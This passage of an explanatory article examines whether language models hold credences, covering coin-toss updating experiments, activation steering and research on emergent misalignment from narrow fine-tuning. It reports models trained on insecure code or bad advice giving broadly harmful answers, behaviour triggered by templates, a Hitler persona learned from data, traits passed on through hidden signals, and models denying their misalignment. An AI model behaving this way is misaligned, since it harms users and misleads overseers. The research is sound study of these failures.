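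A posterior that a model calculates may not be its credence, just as a student can work out the probability that an invented patient has an invented disease without holding any opinion about the patient. In ProteinWorld, the prompt supplies the prior and the likelihoods, so the model can answer correctly by calculating what follows from them. Twenty Questions is better evidence of the model's credences because the model has to supply its own view of, say, whether otters swim.

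Like credences, the calculated numbers guide action. The models used them to choose the next experiment, and Gemma 4 31B with reasoning chose well enough to match the ideal Bayesian in the simple ProteinWorld. A person who works out a probability on paper and then bets on it has a credence, so working in written steps doesn't by itself rule one out. But the number may last only as long as the conversation, since answers from separate conversations often conflicted in Filbry and colleagues' Dutch-book tests. If anything has the credence in such cases, it seems to be the model together with its written reasoning, not the pretrained network alone.

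### Internal and stated updates in games

A model's activations may also follow the evidence more closely than its words do. In poker, an opponent's bets are evidence about the opponent's cards. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama 3.1 70B and found them slightly but clearly closer to what the visible cards alone implied than to a posterior that also used the opponent's actions.

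*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares the beliefs models state with the beliefs that linear probes read from their activations. It tests Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three games: a repeated game with two actions, a version of poker, and a word game in which one player hides their identity. In the repeated game, the model has to infer which of two types of opponent it faces. If one type plays action A 80% of the time and the other 40%, each A should double the odds that the opponent is the first type, whether it comes in round 2 or round 15.

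Sobotka and colleagues calculated the BCC for each round. Early on, it was substantially higher for the internal beliefs than for the stated ones. Both BCCs then declined. The internal one fell especially fast, to below half its initial value by round 10 of the repeated game and by the third turn of the other two. For Llama in the repeated game, the slope of the internal updates started near 1 and later dropped below it, meaning the updates were about the right size at first but became too small.

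The probes learned to predict the true state of the game, so the comparison favours the internal readings, and the uncle problem applies to them too. Sobotka and colleagues say that their "beliefs" need not be beliefs in the philosopher's sense. They also tested directly whether the models use this information, by adding the probe's direction to the activations. In the repeated game, this moved the models' play towards the intended strategy in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, the effect on gpt-oss was no better than chance. The models also left much of the information unused, since they would have earned more in about 95% of the repeated games by choosing the best reply to the belief in their own activations.

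## Why equal predictions can respond differently to new evidence

Suppose one person has tossed a coin twice and seen 1 head, and another has tossed it 40 times and seen 20. Both began with a uniform prior over the coin's bias, so after k heads in n tosses each gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.5 for both. If each then sees one more head, the first person moves to 3/5, or 0.60, and the second to 22/43, or about 0.51.

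The responses differ because the two posteriors have the same mean but different spreads. After k heads in n tosses, Bayes' rule turns the uniform prior over the bias θ into a beta distribution with density proportional to θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k). The mean of this distribution is the probability of heads on the next toss, which is 0.5 in both cases. The standard deviation is 0.22 after the two tosses and 0.08 after the forty, so it can't be inferred from the prediction alone.

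In the example of the curator's painting, the prior of 0.2 and the two likelihoods were enough to determine the posterior. A prediction about a coin averages over many possible biases, so the update also depends on how firmly the person holds the prediction. A prediction's evidence weight is the number of new observations that would influence the updated prediction as much as the original prediction does. The weight is 2 for the first person and 40 for the second.

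### Steering as a change of prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that examples in a prompt act as evidence, while steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations, changes the model's prior. They tested this by asking yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions, answered in the persona of, for example, a psychopath or someone who believes life has no meaning. The steering vector was the average difference between the model's activations after answers that fit the persona and after answers that didn't.

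Their equation for the odds that the model answers like the persona is

ln(odds) = a m + b + γ N^(1 − α)

Here b is the log-odds before any examples or steering, m is the strength of the steering, and N is the number of examples. The constants a and γ convert steering and examples into log-odds, and α makes later examples count for less.

To take some invented figures, let b be −6, γ be 1 and α be 0.5. Without steering, the probability of a persona-like answer is 0.02 after 4 examples, 0.12 after 16 and 0.50 after 36. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.12 with 4 examples, but from 0.12 to 0.50 with 16. Behaviour therefore changes suddenly near even odds, although the log-odds change smoothly. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona takes over:

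N* = (−(a m + b)/γ)^(1/(1 − α))

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants separately for each model and persona. For Llama 3.1 8B, the equation's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98 on average, and the predicted takeover points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. For Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation with the model's probabilities was also 0.98. On a task where the model had to learn scrambled labels for financial news, it was 0.96.

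The four constants account for a lot, but they were fitted to averages over 100 prompts, and most of the steering strengths left out of the fit lay between strengths used in it. Very strong steering pushed the answers towards 50–50, however many examples the prompt contained. In one small model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

The discount on later examples doesn't come from Bayes' rule either. If the examples are independent and equally informative, each should add the same amount to the log-odds, so α would be zero. Bigelow and colleagues added the discount to match the slower learning that earlier studies had measured.

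With a discount, the equation itself implies that equal predictions can respond differently to the same new evidence. In the invented case, 16 examples without steering and 4 examples with steering both give a probability of 0.12. Nine more examples raise the probability to 0.27 without steering and to 0.40 with it.

Calling the steering term a prior is also an interpretation. Bayes' rule adds the log prior odds to the log likelihood ratio, so a constant could belong to either, or could just push the model towards certain answers. A better fit to the curve can't show which it is. A more direct test is to set a belief in different ways and compare how it responds to the same new evidence.

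### Six ways to set a belief about a coin

Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, developed a method for this. They let a model form an internal state from a text, then compare how it responds to several different continuations, because identical answers can come from states that support different later computations. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, applied the idea to coins. They set a model's belief about a coin in one of six ways:

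- list the tosses in order;
- state only the number of heads and tails;
- report a probability from a source with a stated record of accuracy;
- instruct the model to assume a probability;
- list some tosses and steer the model's activations towards more heads or more tails;
- list a few tosses and copy in activations from the end of a longer list.

They measured the belief in two ways. The continuation is the probability the model gives to heads as the next item in the sequence. The estimate is its answer to a question, usually how many heads it expects in the next 100 tosses. For a Bayesian, both measures would imply the same probability of heads.

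In small models, the continuation and the estimate responded differently to the same evidence. When 64 listed tosses had 75% heads instead of 25%, the probability of heads in Llama 3.1 8B's continuation rose by about 0.37, close to the 0.48 that Bayes' rule requires, but its estimate rose by only 0.01. When a source reported the probability instead, the estimate moved by almost the full amount and the continuation hardly changed. This may help explain why models in the earlier coin-flip experiments predicted flips badly even when told the coin's bias.

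The wording of the question accounts for part of the gap. When Llama was asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, its estimate rose by about 0.21. The gap also narrowed in larger models. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate followed the listed tosses almost perfectly, even though the model counted the heads correctly only 7% of the time when asked. But for the smaller models, it is hard to say which number would be the credence. They would need at least one number for each readout, so a single number per case, like Smolin and Wilder's, wouldn't be enough.

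### What 64 observations are worth

To measure evidence weight, Li and colleagues appended the same new tosses to every prompt, usually sixteen with either 25% or 75% heads. They then fitted the equation

new prediction = c + a π + S κ

where π is the proportion of heads in the old evidence and κ the proportion in the new. (This a is unrelated to the one in the steering equation.) The slope a measures how much of the old belief remains, and S how strongly the model responds to the new tosses. With m new tosses, the weight is

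w = m a / S

A Bayesian with a uniform prior who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more has a = 64/82 = 0.78 and S = 16/82 = 0.20, so w is 64. If a model has a = 0.60 and S = 0.30, w is 32, which means its earlier belief has only as much weight as 32 tosses. Because w is proportional to a/S, it doesn't change if the readout pulls every probability towards 0.5 by the same factor.

Across nine open models, 64 tosses were worth between 20 and 53 when the prompt listed them, and between 9 and 151 when it gave only the counts. The weights for five of the models were:

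| Model | Listed, asked about 100 tosses | Counts, asked about 100 tosses | Listed, asked about next toss | Counts, asked about next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Every entry should be 64. Larger models came no closer. On average, models with 8 to 32 billion parameters were off by a factor of about 2.1, and those with 122 to 397 billion were off by a factor of about 2.5. The three largest models, though, gave similar weights to listed tosses and counts when asked about the next toss.

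A simpler comparison, without the equation, leads to the same conclusion. Li and colleagues paired prompts that listed 64 tosses with prompts that gave the counts, choosing pairs for which a model's estimates of the next toss differed by less than 0.02. They then added the same sixteen tosses to both prompts. In four of the six models they ran locally, the estimate based on counts moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the estimate based on listed tosses. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on listed tosses moved 2.5 times as far as the other. Only in Qwen3-32B did both move equally, and even its responses to the two kinds of prompt were very different when it was asked about 100 tosses.

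The layout of the new evidence also mattered. Llama's continuation didn't respond to sixteen new tosses when they followed the original 64 on the same line, but it responded almost twice as strongly as a Bayesian would when they were on a separate line.

These errors nearly disappeared when models reasoned before answering. The three models tested this way gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether the prompt listed the tosses or gave the counts. The models usually wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total. They based their answers on these written counts even when the counts were wrong. In one case, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads instead of 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%.

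Three proprietary models also did much better than the open models without reasoning. GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning switched off, gave 64 listed tosses a weight of 67 to 72 and the counts a weight of 39 to 49. Gemini 4 Argon gave both a weight between 58 and 64, although it reasoned on only 5% of prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 gave both a weight of 66, but its reasoning can't be switched off. So the lack of improvement with size in these open models doesn't extend to the strongest models available.

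### Steering that new evidence undoes

Li and colleagues tested steering on a list of sixteen coin tosses. Their steering vector was the average difference between a model's activations for lists with 75% heads and for lists with 25%. They added it only at the last 4 or 16 positions of the list, and the model processed the text that followed without it.

In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, steering changed the continuation by about as much as a real change in the tosses, and sometimes more. Sixteen new tosses then removed most of the effect. At most 12% of it remained in Llama and at most 24% in Qwen, whereas over 40% of the difference between real lists remained in both. A passage of the same length about a town library removed none of the steering effect, so the new tosses, rather than the extra distance, must have undone it.

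A weakly held prior would also fade quickly, but the new evidence would gain whatever influence the prior lost. For a Bayesian, the share of the old difference that survives and the response to the new tosses, S, therefore add up to 1. For real lists in Llama, the two figures were 0.42 and 0.58. For the longest-lasting of the steered beliefs, they were 0.12 and 0.54, so the steering lost influence that the new tosses did not gain. This looks more like a model going back to the original list than revising a weak belief.

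The result did not hold in Qwen3.8-27B, where the steered difference kept 34–61% of its size after sixteen new tosses, compared with 29% for the difference between real lists. The steering also moved the model's estimate, which it barely did in the two smaller models. Li and colleagues couldn't run a meaningful test on the other three local models because those models' continuations didn't follow the tosses properly.

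None of this contradicts Bigelow and colleagues' equation, since they kept the steering vector in place while the model read the examples. When Li and colleagues did the same with coins, the vector acted in Llama as a constant added to the log-odds, which new tosses didn't remove. But it also weakened the model's response to those tosses, which the equation doesn't allow for. A shifted prior is therefore a reasonable description of how a model behaves during steering, but these results don't show that the model keeps the new prior afterwards, and two of the three models tested apparently didn't.

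In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered one model to put verbs into the past tense and another to translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were, respectively, 77 and 26 times as large as the change in activations when the prompt sets the task. At that natural size, the vectors had almost no effect. If steering reproduced the state that a prompt creates, a change of the natural size should have been enough.

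But editing a model's activations can sometimes change what it uses in later computation. Shih and colleagues also trained models to track a state through several moves and write it down after each one. When they edited the activations for a written state, leaving the visible text unchanged, the models applied the next move to the edited state in 80–91% of cases in the main experiments.

Steering can also change more than the intended belief. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 300 and standard deviation 100. Steering in a straight line towards the activations for a mean of 700 could move the predicted mean to 500, but it also made the predictions much more spread out. Steering along a curve through the activations for the means in between kept the spread close to 100. The equation describes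 steering only by its strength, so it leaves out this kind of side effect.

### Whether models reread the evidence

Li and colleagues propose that models store an answer but not a count of the evidence behind it. A model recomputes the answer from the text each time it makes a prediction, and the answer's weight depends on the evidence recovered in the process. On this account, steering fades because the text contains no tosses that support the steered answer, and writing down the counts helps because the model can then read them.

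The researchers looked for a stored weight and didn't find one. Copying activations from the end of a 64-toss list into an 8-toss list left the short list's weight in Qwen3.8-27B at about 2, compared with 21 for the long list. Adding the average difference in activations between long and short lists didn't raise it either. In another test, they prevented everything after a 64-toss list from attending to its first 48 tosses. Llama's continuation then followed the list only 34% as strongly, and the weight fell to 29% of its earlier value. The model could still attend to the first 48 tosses when it processed the last 16, but it evidently hadn't stored the information from all 64 in those last 16.

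This is decent evidence that the model doesn't store the weight in a single place. It is weaker evidence that the model stores no weight at all, because attention reads the activations already computed for earlier tokens, not the text itself. Those activations could contain partial counts spread over the whole list, and hiding the tosses would hide the counts too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this test can't detect weight stored separately from the content of the belief.

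Network design may also matter. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that a recurrent network updates a running state one token at a time, so it has to carry forward whatever its later predictions need, while a transformer can recompute it from the context. Qwen3.8-27B uses a recurrent state instead of ordinary attention in three of every four layers, which might be why it kept the steered belief. But it is the only model of this kind in the steering test, and it is also from a newer generation than the two 8B models. Two larger models with the same design were no better at giving 64 tosses their proper weight.

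Rereading can be consistent with Bayes' rule. A statistician who remembers nothing but recounts every toss from a notebook before each prediction gives 64 tosses a weight of exactly 64. The account explains why the form of the evidence could matter, but not why the same 64 tosses should have a weight of 20 in one case and 151 in another. A model may still have a credence when it makes a prediction, but the account suggests that how firmly it holds that credence depends on the text in its context and the question asked.

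After fine-tuning, the model has no such text in its prompt to refer to. Li and colleagues didn't test this case, but they suggest training two models to make the same prediction, one on examples of the evidence and the other directly on the probability. They would then check whether both models change their predictions equally fast when new evidence contradicts them.

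## Whether fine-tuning acts as evidence about the speaker

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers on subjects that the training examples never mentioned. For instance, models trained to write insecure code have also praised Nazis and given dangerous medical advice. One explanation is that the examples act as evidence about the speaker. Someone who puts security holes in other people's code is probably careless or malicious in general, and a model that imitates this person will give worse answers on other subjects too.

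### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends this explanation to a general account of AI assistants. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines its picture of one of them, the assistant. To predict the effect of training on a question and its answer, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would answer that way. The training should make the assistant more like that character.

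Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.99 to the assistant being careful and 0.01 to its being reckless. (All figures here are invented.) When asked for ordinary code, a careful assistant leaves a security hole 2% of the time, and a reckless one 60% of the time. An example with a security hole therefore multiplies the odds of recklessness by 30 and raises the probability of recklessness from 0.01 to 0.233.

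A user now asks how to make money quickly. A careful assistant gives harmful advice 0.1% of the time and a reckless one 40% of the time, so the probability of harmful advice is

before: 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.005
after: 0.767 × 0.001 + 0.233 × 0.40 = 0.094

The example contained nothing about money, but it changed the answer because both depend on the assistant's character. If the user had asked for insecure code to show to a class, both kinds of assistant might have written it 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the answer about money would stay the same.

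### Insecure code and the classroom control

Jan Betley and co-authors ran this experiment on real models in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly.

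Betley and co-authors also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a course on computer security. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. This tests the explanation well, because the code stayed the same and only its implications about the speaker changed.

The result fits the toy case only loosely. With a likelihood ratio of 30, three examples would make recklessness 99.6% probable, and the other 5,997 would add almost nothing. The fit is even more fragile in the classroom version. If a reckless assistant wrote the code 95% of the time instead of 90%, 85 examples would raise the probability of recklessness to 50%, and a few hundred would make it nearly certain. A strict Bayesian would therefore have avoided misalignment only if the careful assistant was at least as likely as the reckless one to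 write the code. Gradient steps don't add up log likelihood ratios like this, so the control supports a rough kind of inference about the speaker rather than conditioning on each example.

A simpler explanation would be that the new training wears away the model's safety training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports testing this on a version of GPT-4o that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before the narrow fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, all in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers made it broadly misaligned, about as much as the same fine-tuning did to versions with safety training. A loss of safety training therefore can't be the whole explanation.

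### Other evidence for persona selection, and its authors' doubts

Marks and colleagues cite several similar cases. A model that learned to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were speaking in the nineteenth century. Another model, trained on documents stating that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German, replied in German when told to be Pangolin, although its training data included no examples of Pangolin's replies.

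Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside models as a sign that the shift in training resembles conditioning. In GPT-4o, one feature that becomes more active with emergent misalignment also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, and steering with it increases or suppresses the misbehaviour. Separate work found directions in activation space for traits such as "evil", and both prompts and training can shift a model along them. This evidence suggests that fine-tuning reuses representations learned in pretraining, but activations could shift along a shared direction for many reasons, and the size of the shift may be unrelated to Bayes' rule.

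Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is conditioning, partly because of a coin-flip experiment. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a dice problem, which the model likes, and a plan to poison a city's water supply, which it doesn't. The model continued with the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Over many such messages, the pretrained model typically gave each result about 50%. If fine-tuning only changed the model's picture of the assistant, it should not change the model's predictions about a user's coin flip. Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's traits may have affected the rest of the model's text, but that would already be a departure from pure prediction.

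They are also unsure how complete their account is. Post-trained models have some features that pretrained ones lack. In one study these were under 1% of features, but features that carry over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to find. Longer post-training could also create goals that don't belong to any persona.

### Inference or accumulation

Nadaf contrasts two accounts of why the misbehaviour spreads. On the inference account, bad examples are evidence about their author, and the model revises its estimate of the author's character, which it uses when answering on any subject. On the accumulation account, the spread is a side effect of optimization, because some of the changes that help with the narrow task also affect other answers.

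Nadaf looked for an estimate of the speaker's character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same responses twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious, so any difference in the activations had to come from the description. Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and for each subject kept the four directions that captured most of the difference. The subspaces for different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

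Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while deleting the part of each activation vector that lay in the shared subspace. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, whereas deleting a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the shared subspace to the activations of the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

These are large effects with good controls, and they show that broad misalignment in this model depends on a structure that was already there. But the projection also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have removed the ability to represent any bad character. The result also doesn't show that training weighs evidence. Gradient updates could instead accumulate along an existing direction because that makes the bad advice more probable, changing unrelated answers as a side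 effect.

Nadaf's results are weak on the more informative comparison, between insecure code and the same code for a class. The first training step on insecure code raised the log-probability of misaligned answers, relative to aligned ones, slightly more than the first step on the classroom version did. The difference had the expected sign in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, but it was only about 7% of the movement the two steps shared. After adjusting for step size, training on harmless chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than insecure code did.

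The difference was gone by the end of training. Another model judged the models' free answers and rated 1.8–5.2% of them misaligned for models trained on insecure code, and 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the classroom version. So the key result of Betley and co-authors did not appear in the model where Nadaf found the subspace. Nadaf favours the inference account, but these figures give it little support.

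Nadaf also tested a stronger version of the account, which predicts that the model could change its estimate of the speaker with almost no loss of predictive accuracy. At an ordinary minimum, a small change of size t raises the loss in proportion to t². Along an unusually flat direction, the loss would rise more slowly, for example in proportion to t⁴. The measured exponent was 2.001, so there was no flat direction, and the loss rose about seven times as steeply as along random directions. This rules out the stronger version but not the basic idea, because a model that uses the speaker's character to predict most of its text should predict less accurately when it gets that character wrong.

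The two accounts also differ in what they predict when the bad data covers more subjects. Someone who gives bad medical advice may just know little about medicine, but someone who gives bad advice on four subjects is more likely to be reckless. The inference account therefore predicts that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects will cause more broad misalignment. Nadaf's main measure showed this effect, but it reversed when the measure also included changes in the probability of aligned answers. The judged rate of misalignment was 26.9% for four subjects and averaged 15.4% for one, a difference that could be due to chance. All of these results come from one 14-billion-parameter model that had already been post-trained, so they can't show that pretraining created the subspace.

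Misalignment can also spread through data from which a human reader could learn nothing about the author. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes training on number sequences written by a misaligned version of GPT-4.1. This could cause misalignment even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. If a misaligned model writes some numbers slightly more often than other models do, those numbers are evidence about their author in the Bayesian sense. But no familiar kind of villain prefers those numbers, so the result is hard to explain as a choice among characters from pretraining.

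### Misbehaviour that depends on the context

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that models given harmful fine-tuning misbehave less on prompts that are further from the training prompts. A model that had simply concluded "the assistant is reckless" should misbehave on all sorts of questions. The researchers used the model before harmful fine-tuning to measure how far each test prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts. The rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and chose the layer that worked best.

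Across four models, the correlation averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code and −0.08 with a prompt telling the model to be evil. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of a general evil persona. That seems right, but the inference account doesn't depend on such a persona. A person who gives bad advice about medicines is more likely to give bad advice about diets than about chess, so a sensible inference would also weaken with distance.

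Their experiments on format are harder to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning acts as evidence about the speaker. They rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, and misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. Format shouldn't matter so much if the model is inferring the speaker's character. The direction of the change inside the model also depended on format. In one Olmo model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Nadaf also found that three separately trained models had shifted in nearly the same direction, but all of them had learned from advice, so some of the agreement may reflect their shared format.

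*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in which questions got harmful answers afterward. The rest depended partly on the training data. A Bayesian posterior also depends on both a prior and evidence, but almost any learning that starts from an existing model depends on both that model and the new data, so this result is evidence only of generalization.

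Sometimes the misbehaviour disappears from ordinary tests but returns in contexts that resemble the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but it did so 25.0% of the time when told to put its answer in a Python template.

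A Bayesian could have learned the same thing. The mixed data contain a reckless speaker in code and a decent one in conversation, so the template, like the forum heading in the Moon example, is evidence about which speaker comes next. Fine-tuning on poisonous recipes for fish and safe ones for everything else had a similar effect. GPT-4o then gave misaligned replies 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one bored on a road trip.

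The classroom control can also produce misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the classroom version of the insecure code and found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. When the questions came with a note that the user was preparing materials for a class and had legitimate purposes, the rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. The effect varies by model, since GPT-4o reached only 0.3%. The GPT-4.1 result is a problem for the simplest form of the inference account, in which a teacher's request should explain the insecure code without any malice.

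Another experiment is even harder to describe as inference. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Given that instruction, the models said their name was Hitler almost every time. They often did so even when told never to adopt any unexpected characters. An instruction with the opposite meaning is no reason to expect Hitler, so the models had apparently learned to associate him with some of the instruction's words.

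### Whether one persona explains the behaviour

If training only changes which persona the assistant has, a model should still play other characters as well as before. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) tested this with 100 personas, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants. As each persona, each model answered 30 questions about morality ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5.

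After training on insecure code, the answers became more extreme and less stable. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code. Across four model families, a measure of how consistent repeated answers were fell by 75% on average after insecure code and by 60% after secure code. Most of the instability therefore comes from this kind of fine-tuning in general, and only the rest can be due to the harmful content.

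Costa and Vicente call the damage persona-model collapse, meaning that the model loses some of its ability to tell characters apart. They also found that Qwen3-235B's activations for different personas varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code. The number of directions was 10.5% lower in the last layer, but averaged over all layers it was hardly lower than in the version trained on secure code. Conditioning on evidence about the assistant would not affect the tour guide, so some of the change was not this kind of update. The assistant's persona may also have shifted, and Costa and Vicente allow that both may have happened.

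The assistant's new persona isn't consistent either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets, then asked each resulting model whether it was more like an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always chose the aligned one, although they too gave harmful answers. The model trained on insecure code picked out its own response 97% of the time when the response was harmless, but only 14% when it was very harmful.

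A defender of persona selection can explain the model's denial, but could have explained an admission just as easily. Someone who secretly plants security holes would plausibly deny it, and a malicious character might well admit to being malicious. Such results can't count for or against the account unless it specifies in advance which character a dataset suggests. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that training can strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without strengthening those behind self-description, in which case the model isn't updating on one character with a fixed set of traits.

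### Training a model against its own beliefs

Wrong answers are a better test of whether a model infers things about the speaker, because what they imply depends on what the model already believes. Suppose an honest speaker puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid once in 1,000 answers and in the Gulf of Mexico once in a million, while a liar gives each answer once in 100. "Madrid" then multiplies the odds that the speaker is a liar by 10, and "the Gulf of Mexico" multiplies them by 10,000. Training a model on answers it finds less believable should therefore make it more dishonest, even if the answers are harmless.

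In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. In all four areas, misalignment correlated strongly with how little the model had believed the answers before training.

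More extreme answers also differ in other ways, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 12 recent news events. For each event, they trained models to state the same false outcome, using answers produced in one of two ways. Some answers came from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. Others came from a model whose prompt described a world in which it was true. The researchers removed these prompts before training, so the trained models saw only questions and answers. The second method caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. With the first method, misalignment correlated at 0.96 with how strongly a probe indicated that the model still represented the true outcome.

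This is better evidence of an update than the spread of misbehaviour alone. The false claim stayed the same, but its likely implications about the speaker changed, because someone who lives in a world where the claim is true isn't lying when they make it. The result also suggests that a model's own degree of belief affects what it learns from an example, which would be a natural role for a credence.

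Villegas-Suarez and colleagues instead attribute the misalignment to an inconsistency between what the model states and what it still represents as true. Their results fit either explanation. The two sets of training answers also differed in wording, and nobody edited the model's belief to see whether misalignment changed with it. Before training, directions for traits such as dishonesty responded about equally to both sets, although one set caused more misalignment. If the examples acted as evidence about character, one might expect those directions to respond differently to the two sets. A more direct test would measure the probability the original model gives each training answer when writing as an honest speaker and as a liar, then check whether the ratio of the two probabilities predicts how much the model's other answers change.

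## Whether fine-tuning revises factual beliefs as evidence should

Training documents can also be evidence about the world. Suppose a model starts with a credence of 0.001 that the standard temperature for baking a cake is 450°F. (It is 350°F, and the other figures here are invented.) It then trains on a textbook that gives 450°F, and textbooks are 50 times as likely to print that figure if it is right. Bayes' rule raises the credence to 0.048, and a second, independent textbook raises it to 0.71. A model that conditioned on such reports would behave as follows:

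- It would resist implausible claims. One textbook would take a claim from 0.1 to 0.85, but this one only reaches 0.048.
- It would discount poor sources. A website that is only 1.2 times as likely to print the figure if it is right would raise the credence from 0.001 to 0.0012.
- It would ignore copies. After the first textbook, a reprint would leave the credence at 0.048.
- It would change related beliefs to match. If the model thinks bakeries replace their ovens within ten years with probability 0.8 at 450°F and 0.3 at 350°F, two textbooks should raise its probability of early replacement from 0.30 to 0.66, even if neither mentions it.

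### Model editing as belief revision

Early work on this problem was called model editing, which means changing a model's answer to one question by slightly adjusting its weights. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this is the old philosophical problem of belief revision, and that the usual setup leaves out much of what rational revision requires. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source or supporting evidence, so nothing determines how strongly the model should believe it. It is also unclear whose belief the edit changes if the model imitates many speakers.

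It is also unclear which probability an edit should change. A model could express 80% confidence that *Cowboy Carter* is Beyoncé's latest album by giving the title a probability of 0.8, or by giving a probability of 1 to the title followed by "I am 80% sure of it". Raising the probability of the title needn't change what the model then says about its confidence. Hase and colleagues also see little reason to expect a few gradient steps to produce rational revision, because predicting a fixed body of text never requires a model to revise anything.

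They tested this on artificial data with a known right answer. They trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on simple sentences about people and places, in which some properties depended on others. A person's occupation, for example, depended on where they had studied. A Bayesian program learned from the same sentences by counting, and calculated

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation given school) × P(school)

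where the sum runs over schools. If the program is 95% sure that someone attended a school where 60% of people become politicians, and the figure elsewhere is 10%, it gives "politician" a probability of 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.575.

The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer on one new fact at a time, such as a different university for the writer Grace Stone Coates. The program received the same fact as strong evidence, equal to 1,000 observations or just enough to make the fact 95% probable. The transformer learned the new facts almost perfectly. But where a new fact should have changed the answer about a dependent property, the transformer's answer matched the program's only 1% of the time. Its average error on those probabilities rose from 0.34 to 0.59, while its answers about other people hardly changed.

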